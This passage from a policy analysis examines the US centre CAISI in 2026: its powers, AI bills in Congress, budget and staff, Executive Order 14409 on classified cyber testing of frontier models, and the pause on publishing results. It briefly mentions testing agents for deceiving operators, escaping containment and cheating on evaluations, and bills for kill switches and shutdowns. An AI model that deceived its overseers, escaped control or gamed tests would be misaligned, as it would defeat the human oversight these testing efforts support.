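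FAS is more cautious than ARI. It says current legal authorities "may suffice" for the core work, and asks the White House to study whether CAISI+ would need more powers. These could include a right of access to models and the power to subpoena information about incidents, much as federal investigators can after a plane crash. The study would start with existing laws such as the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

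The wider government can already put pressure on developers. Trump boasted in September of "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) argues that the administration's unpublished framework for frontier models, though voluntary on paper, works as a de facto licensing system. If so, developers are less free to refuse a test than the agreements suggest. But CAISI has this leverage only as long as the White House chooses to provide it.

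### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The following are the main ones that would change CAISI's position or give the government a firmer role in testing.

| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's CAISI bill (House) | Write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year | House Science Committee approved it unanimously, 25 June 2026 |
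| Young's S. 3952, with Cantwell as co-sponsor | Write CAISI into law, with voluntary testing standards | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced; short of the support it needs in mid-September |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Introduced |
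| Lieu and Moran's bill | Require a "kill switch"; let Homeland Security order shutdowns | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST standards, continuous testing by government and outside groups, independent audits | Principles only, October 2026 |

The first two proposals would make CAISI permanent, so a Commerce Secretary could no longer redefine or close it with a press release, but developers could still refuse to take part. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) notes that Jay Obernolte's bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

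People who want more safety rules have criticized the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). When Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June, a safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on keeping models contained. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) linked his push to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

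Senate negotiators have discussed stronger powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that their draft would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. This is probably the bill that Majority Leader John Thune has been preparing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not released a text by mid-September.

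These proposals would give much of the new authority to other agencies. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran chose Homeland Security for emergency shutdowns (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Cantwell would have NIST write the standards, but an aide suggested that outside testers might be better able to check whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Congress could therefore make testing compulsory without changing CAISI much.

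In mid-September, none of the bills had enough support to pass. After the November elections, the industry coalition Chamber of Progress asked the next Congress to set federal safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Democrats take over the majority in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

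### Money and staff

CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026 was at most $10 million. In November, ABC News still reported $10 million a year, which it said was about one-eighth of what the British institute receives. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, put the figure at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund spread over two years. IFP also estimated the cost of CAISI's tasks under the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's statement.

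| Budget | US$ million a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's fiscal 2026 appropriation | up to 10 |
| The same, plus the year's share of the loan | about 15 |
| Obernolte's bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | 20 |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | 26 |
| Trump's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 |
| FAS's CAISI+ | 67–155, plus 155–275 once for set-up |
| The UK institute, from the one-eighth comparison | about 80 |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | 84 |
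| Obernolte's amendment, later withdrawn | 100 |

IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so a $15 million budget would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent all of it on them. FAS wants 80 to 150 technical staff. Obernolte's bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. He proposed amendments to remove the cap and raise the authorization to $100 million, but withdrew both because the right figures were not yet clear. An authorization only sets a limit on funding, and Congress must appropriate the money separately.

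Some of the larger sums would pay for work outside the mandate, such as the international standards and industry liaison included in IFP's $84 million. The two items closest to the mandate are developing evaluations and standards ($24.6 million) and monitoring AI progress and running the tests ($13.7 million). They total $38.3 million before computing, contractors and other overheads, about two and a half times CAISI's present funds. Under IFP's "limited" version, CAISI could run core tests on new models but would have little capacity for outside partners. Trump's request is close to this version, though officials prepared it before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

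Security accounts for most of the set-up cost of CAISI+. Some tests require a full copy of a model's weights, which a hostile state would like to steal, and some use secret data such as nuclear weapon designs. FAS therefore proposes a site that is disconnected from outside networks and could withstand attacks by foreign governments. The site could need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Much of this would serve classified work, so it is a less useful guide to what the unclassified mandate needs.

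The British institute's actual budget, which is close to IFP's estimate for an "equipped" CAISI, is a better guide to what CAISI needs than Britain's share of government spending. IFP calculates that CAISI would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does. But an American office does not have to run ten times as many tests just because the American government is larger.

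CAISI has a small budget, but FAS itself credits it with "rigorous model evaluations". More money would not solve every problem. IFP complains that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, but that was at least partly because agencies failed to share access.

Congress is only partly to blame for the shortage. NIST has an account of about $1.1 billion for its laboratories, and IFP estimates that roughly 70% of it is flexible. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the flexible part. Other NIST laboratories would lose that money, which may be why nobody has done it.

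### Four months without a permanent director

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns left in April after less than a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026), and ABC News reported that he was fired. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no public reason. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. Raman was also new to NIST. He had arrived from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering, when NIST (2026) announced his confirmation on 6 July.

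In early November, Raman was still acting head of CAISI while also running the rest of NIST. The lack of a permanent director probably matters more at CAISI than it would at a regulator, because CAISI cannot order anyone to cooperate. It depends on its director to persuade companies, find money inside the department and get other agencies to respond.

### What would settle the disagreements

The best evidence on scope would come from comparing the results of propensity tests with the incidents companies later report. If the agents that misbehave in tests also cause more incidents, CAISI would have a risk that meets both readings of "demonstrable" and a strong reason to put autonomy back on the list. If the test results don't predict incidents, Lutnick's preference for capabilities would look wiser. CAISI could also request such tests under its existing agreements and see which developers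 refuse, to find out whether a wider scope deters them.

Resolving the dispute over powers requires a list of every major American model released since June 2025, with the date CAISI received access, the version it received and what the developer did about the findings. CAISI could publish most of this without revealing a dangerous result. A list with no gaps would weaken the case for compulsion, at least for the five companies with agreements. Even one or two gaps among the most capable models would strengthen it, because testing matters most for those models.

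Comparing CAISI with its British counterpart could help show whether its budget is enough, because the two institutes have tested some of the same models and the British one has about eight times the money. If the British institute regularly finds dangerous abilities or broken safeguards that CAISI missed, budget is a likely explanation. If their findings mostly agree, CAISI may need extra money mainly for biological and chemical tests, about which little is public. A record of the tests that CAISI turned down for lack of staff would help Congress choose between $20 million and $100 million, which Obernolte admitted it could not yet do.

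## Who should lead the testing, and whether results should be public

By spring 2026, CAISI was the federal government's main office for testing new AI models. On 2 June, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told other agencies to build a secret cyber test. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the order to Anthropic's April announcement that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

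### How the executive order works

In section 3 of the order, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system for models with advanced cyber skills. According to the text in the Federal Register, it works like this:

1. The three agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and keep it up to date.
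2. They determine a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy from the White House), the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
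4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but pulled it at the last minute after technology executives objected. CSIS sees the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about security and those worried about slowing the industry.

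The Commerce Department has a minor role. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the benchmark and the access arrangements. But the NSA director does not have to consult Commerce about the determination in step 2. The order does not mention CAISI.

Trump also included a clause against licensing. Nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

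### What this leaves for CAISI

CAISI has formally lost no authority, since its mandate covers unclassified evaluations and Biden had already given classified cyber testing to the NSA in 2024. But more now depends on the classified testing. If CAISI finds a worrying capability, it can tell the developer, whereas a finding by the NSA brings the model into a scheme that affects when the government sees it and which companies get it early. A developer with a few weeks before a launch will probably put the NSA's test first.

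The order covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI still leads the unclassified work on biological and chemical weapons, the fields in which it has published least. Some of that work has continued through a partner, Scale AI, which in October published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's work with the centre. DualChem is a tool for testers and does not include CAISI findings about any particular model.

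People close to the process disagreed about how much the order changed. CSIS said five leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and described the order as largely an expansion of that practice to more agencies. Some administration officials complained that a new group was getting work CAISI already did, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's report. CAISI's newest agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, so it could still contribute to the classified work if the NSA wanted its help.

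### The halt to publication

The Journal's unnamed sources said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The instruction reportedly came amid growing fear that criminals or terrorists could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the instruction had intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess the most powerful models.

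The reason for the pause does not fit the order well. Pausing cyber findings would make sense while the NSA decided what to classify, but the order did not direct anyone to prepare a biological test, and the pause seems to have covered all of CAISI's reports.

On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish again. In his letter, released with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and did not challenge its new role. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible".

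CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, less than three weeks later. Later evidence suggests that the pause did not apply to Chinese models, rather than that it had ended. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and on 8 November ABC News wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The July assessment shows that this claim is too broad, but ABC would have been unlikely to make it if CAISI had resumed normal publication. The AI Action Plan's instruction to publish covers only Chinese models, which also supports this explanation.

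CAISI has not resumed publishing about American models, though it was publishing little about them before the pause. Its last full report on a named American model dates from December 2024. The pause mattered because CAISI might otherwise have published reports on newer models. By June it had access to models far more capable than those it had described in 2024, and the public had good reason to want an independent account of them.

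### Whether publication helps attackers

One argument for having the security agencies lead the testing is their expertise. NSA staff study how foreign states break into networks, so they can build tests around methods that no public benchmark includes. Secret tests also stay useful for longer, which is why CAISI keeps some of its tasks private. Publishing that one model was unusually good at a certain kind of intrusion would also show criminals which model to try. The White House has said little about its reasoning. When the Journal asked, a spokeswoman replied that the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

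Budd's letter contains much of the case for a civilian body. He argued that published findings help other researchers and benchmark developers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek gave companies the information they needed to avoid insecure Chinese models. Outsiders can also catch mistakes in a public test. For example, CAISI published figures on cheating, which let other testers look for the same problem. A classified benchmark could have a similar fault for years without anyone outside the government noticing.

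Whether results should be public depends on what CAISI would publish and who already has the model. Details of a flaw help attackers immediately if it is unfixed, but are less dangerous once the developer has fixed it. OpenAI described the flaws in ChatGPT Agent only after fixing them, and that account probably helped other developers more than it helped criminals. A score alone reveals even less, and anyone who read Anthropic's announcement already knew that Mythos was good at writing exploits.

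Attackers can run their own tests on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, so keeping the results secret mostly hurts defenders. By contrast, Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, so criminals could not easily act on a report about its abilities, but few buyers needed one either.

Secrecy is easiest to defend in biology. A report on which steps of making a pathogen a model can help with might remain useful to a terrorist for years, whereas a company can patch a browser within days. Yet the order imposed secrecy on cyber testing and left out biology.

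In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the tests may need to stay secret but wants the government to publish how the process works. At a minimum, she asks for annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, plus prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. These disclosures seem unlikely to help an attacker.

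De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that brought a product under the rules, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could therefore work out in advance whether the rules applied to them.

The comparison is imperfect because anyone can check a key length, but no equally simple number exists for hacking ability. The nearest substitute is the amount of computing used to train a model. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts. But more efficient methods can produce the same ability with less computing, and further training can add new skills with little extra computing. De Mooy recognizes this and treats computing as a first screen. Developers would know from a public threshold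 that they might face a review, and testers would then measure what the model can do.

### Who checks the NSA

If the benchmark stays secret, someone still has to check its quality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA director set the standard and then decide which models meet it. The order is unclear about whether the director makes that second decision. "Such a determination" follows a phrase about the threshold and may refer to the threshold alone, and a later passage has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model is covered. But even if the director only sets the threshold, the order does not assign anyone else to decide which models meet it.

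Combining the two jobs makes errors hard to find. The NSA could set the threshold so high that a dangerous model escapes review, or so low that ordinary models are reviewed, and a developer that disagrees cannot rerun a test it has never seen. The NSA also has interests of its own, because it breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones, and early knowledge of a powerful hacking tool is useful for both.

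Keeping the jobs together has some advantages. Deciding how much hacking ability is too much requires knowing what enemies can already do, and the NSA knows this. A review can take at most 30 days, and handing a model from one organization to another would use up some of that time.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using outside assessors while leaving the final decision to the government. The Pentagon would appoint as assessors some of its federally funded research centres, which are private or university-run organizations that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MITRE's security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, under which outside assessors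 check cloud services before federal agencies use them.

This would be an improvement, but the centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Their main funder is the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to say that an NSA benchmark was poor. CAISI has no such tie to the Pentagon and already runs cyber tests, so it would be a natural second checker, provided its staff had the necessary clearances.

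The proposal does give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the job of publishing criteria for choosing trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. De Mooy estimated that roughly 100 organizations had early access in August, with no public rules for how they got it. A hospital or a small software firm cannot sensibly apply for trusted-partner status without knowing the requirements. NIST routinely writes public standards of this kind, and publishing these would reveal nothing about the secret tests.

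The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, objects to the whole direction of policy. In its *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews welcomed the clause against licensing but saw signs of "a growing government role" in identifying frontier models and selecting partners. He argued that the government is not a neutral referee, because it also buys, funds and regulates AI and uses it in the military, so cooperation on security could turn into favours for selected firms.

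Crews was writing about the order, not CAISI. His objection applies much more strongly to a body that decides who gets a model early than to one that tests the model and publishes a score, which buyers can ignore.

### Whether developers can still refuse

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the clause against licensing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable American models. The bureau apparently acted on a tip from another company that foreign adversaries might get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The public lost access altogether, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The shutdown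 lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy.

The clause did not prevent this because it limits only what section 3 authorizes. The bureau relied on export law, and Trump preserved agencies' existing powers in another part of the order. So the government could run a voluntary review through the NSA and still restrict a model through Commerce.

OpenAI's next launch was more cautious. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to start this way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The order covers access before a model goes to trusted partners, but this request affected the stage between release to partners and release to the public, for which the order sets no time limit.

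In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner uses these events to argue that the scheme amounts to licensing. He objects that the President controls releases without published rules, court review or clear authority from Congress, though he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He also suspects a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with the company. Allies of the administration have denied that the fight played a part.

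"Licensing" may be too strong a word for one restriction and one request. A licensing system has an application, a standard and a decision, and no developer could have looked up any of these in June. In that respect the companies were worse off than licence holders. They could legally refuse a test, but after what happened to Anthropic they could not know what would happen if they did. It would be good evidence that the choice was real if a developer had declined the review, released a powerful model and suffered no penalty, but no such case has become public.

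The restrictions also put CAISI in an awkward position, because it asks developers to hand over models with their safeguards removed and belongs to the Commerce Department, as does the bureau that shut down Anthropic's models. There is no sign that a CAISI test led to the shutdown, but a company lawyer might now ask whether CAISI could pass a bad result to the bureau.

### The August framework and the October task force

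The access scheme was due by the start of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the scheme was final and that officials would meet companies about it the next day. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a voluntary way to test hacking capabilities, so it apparently kept to the order's narrow subject. The White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

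Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuse of presidential power, sued to obtain the framework under the freedom-of-information law. In September the government handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages showed little except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, said secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes.

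The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed some open questions, including whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would directly affect CAISI, because it has tested models jointly with the British institute. The public also does not know whether CAISI has any role in the framework beyond the advice NIST's director gives.

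On 4 October Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, which he said would coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the group's leader. The co-leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too. None of these officials comes from Commerce or NIST, and Trump announced no role for CAISI.

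The Force followed a White House meeting at which the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary pact with four layers of safety controls. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding". Someone would have to check whether the companies keep their promises, and CAISI has the agreements and technical staff to do at least part of the checking. By early November the administration had not said who would be responsible for it.

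In November, ABC News cited two anonymous former officials who said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the centre could gain standing, and perhaps money, from being closer to the President. If the critics are right, the interference would be hard to detect while CAISI publishes nothing about American models, because outsiders could not compare officials' later statements with the original findings. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.
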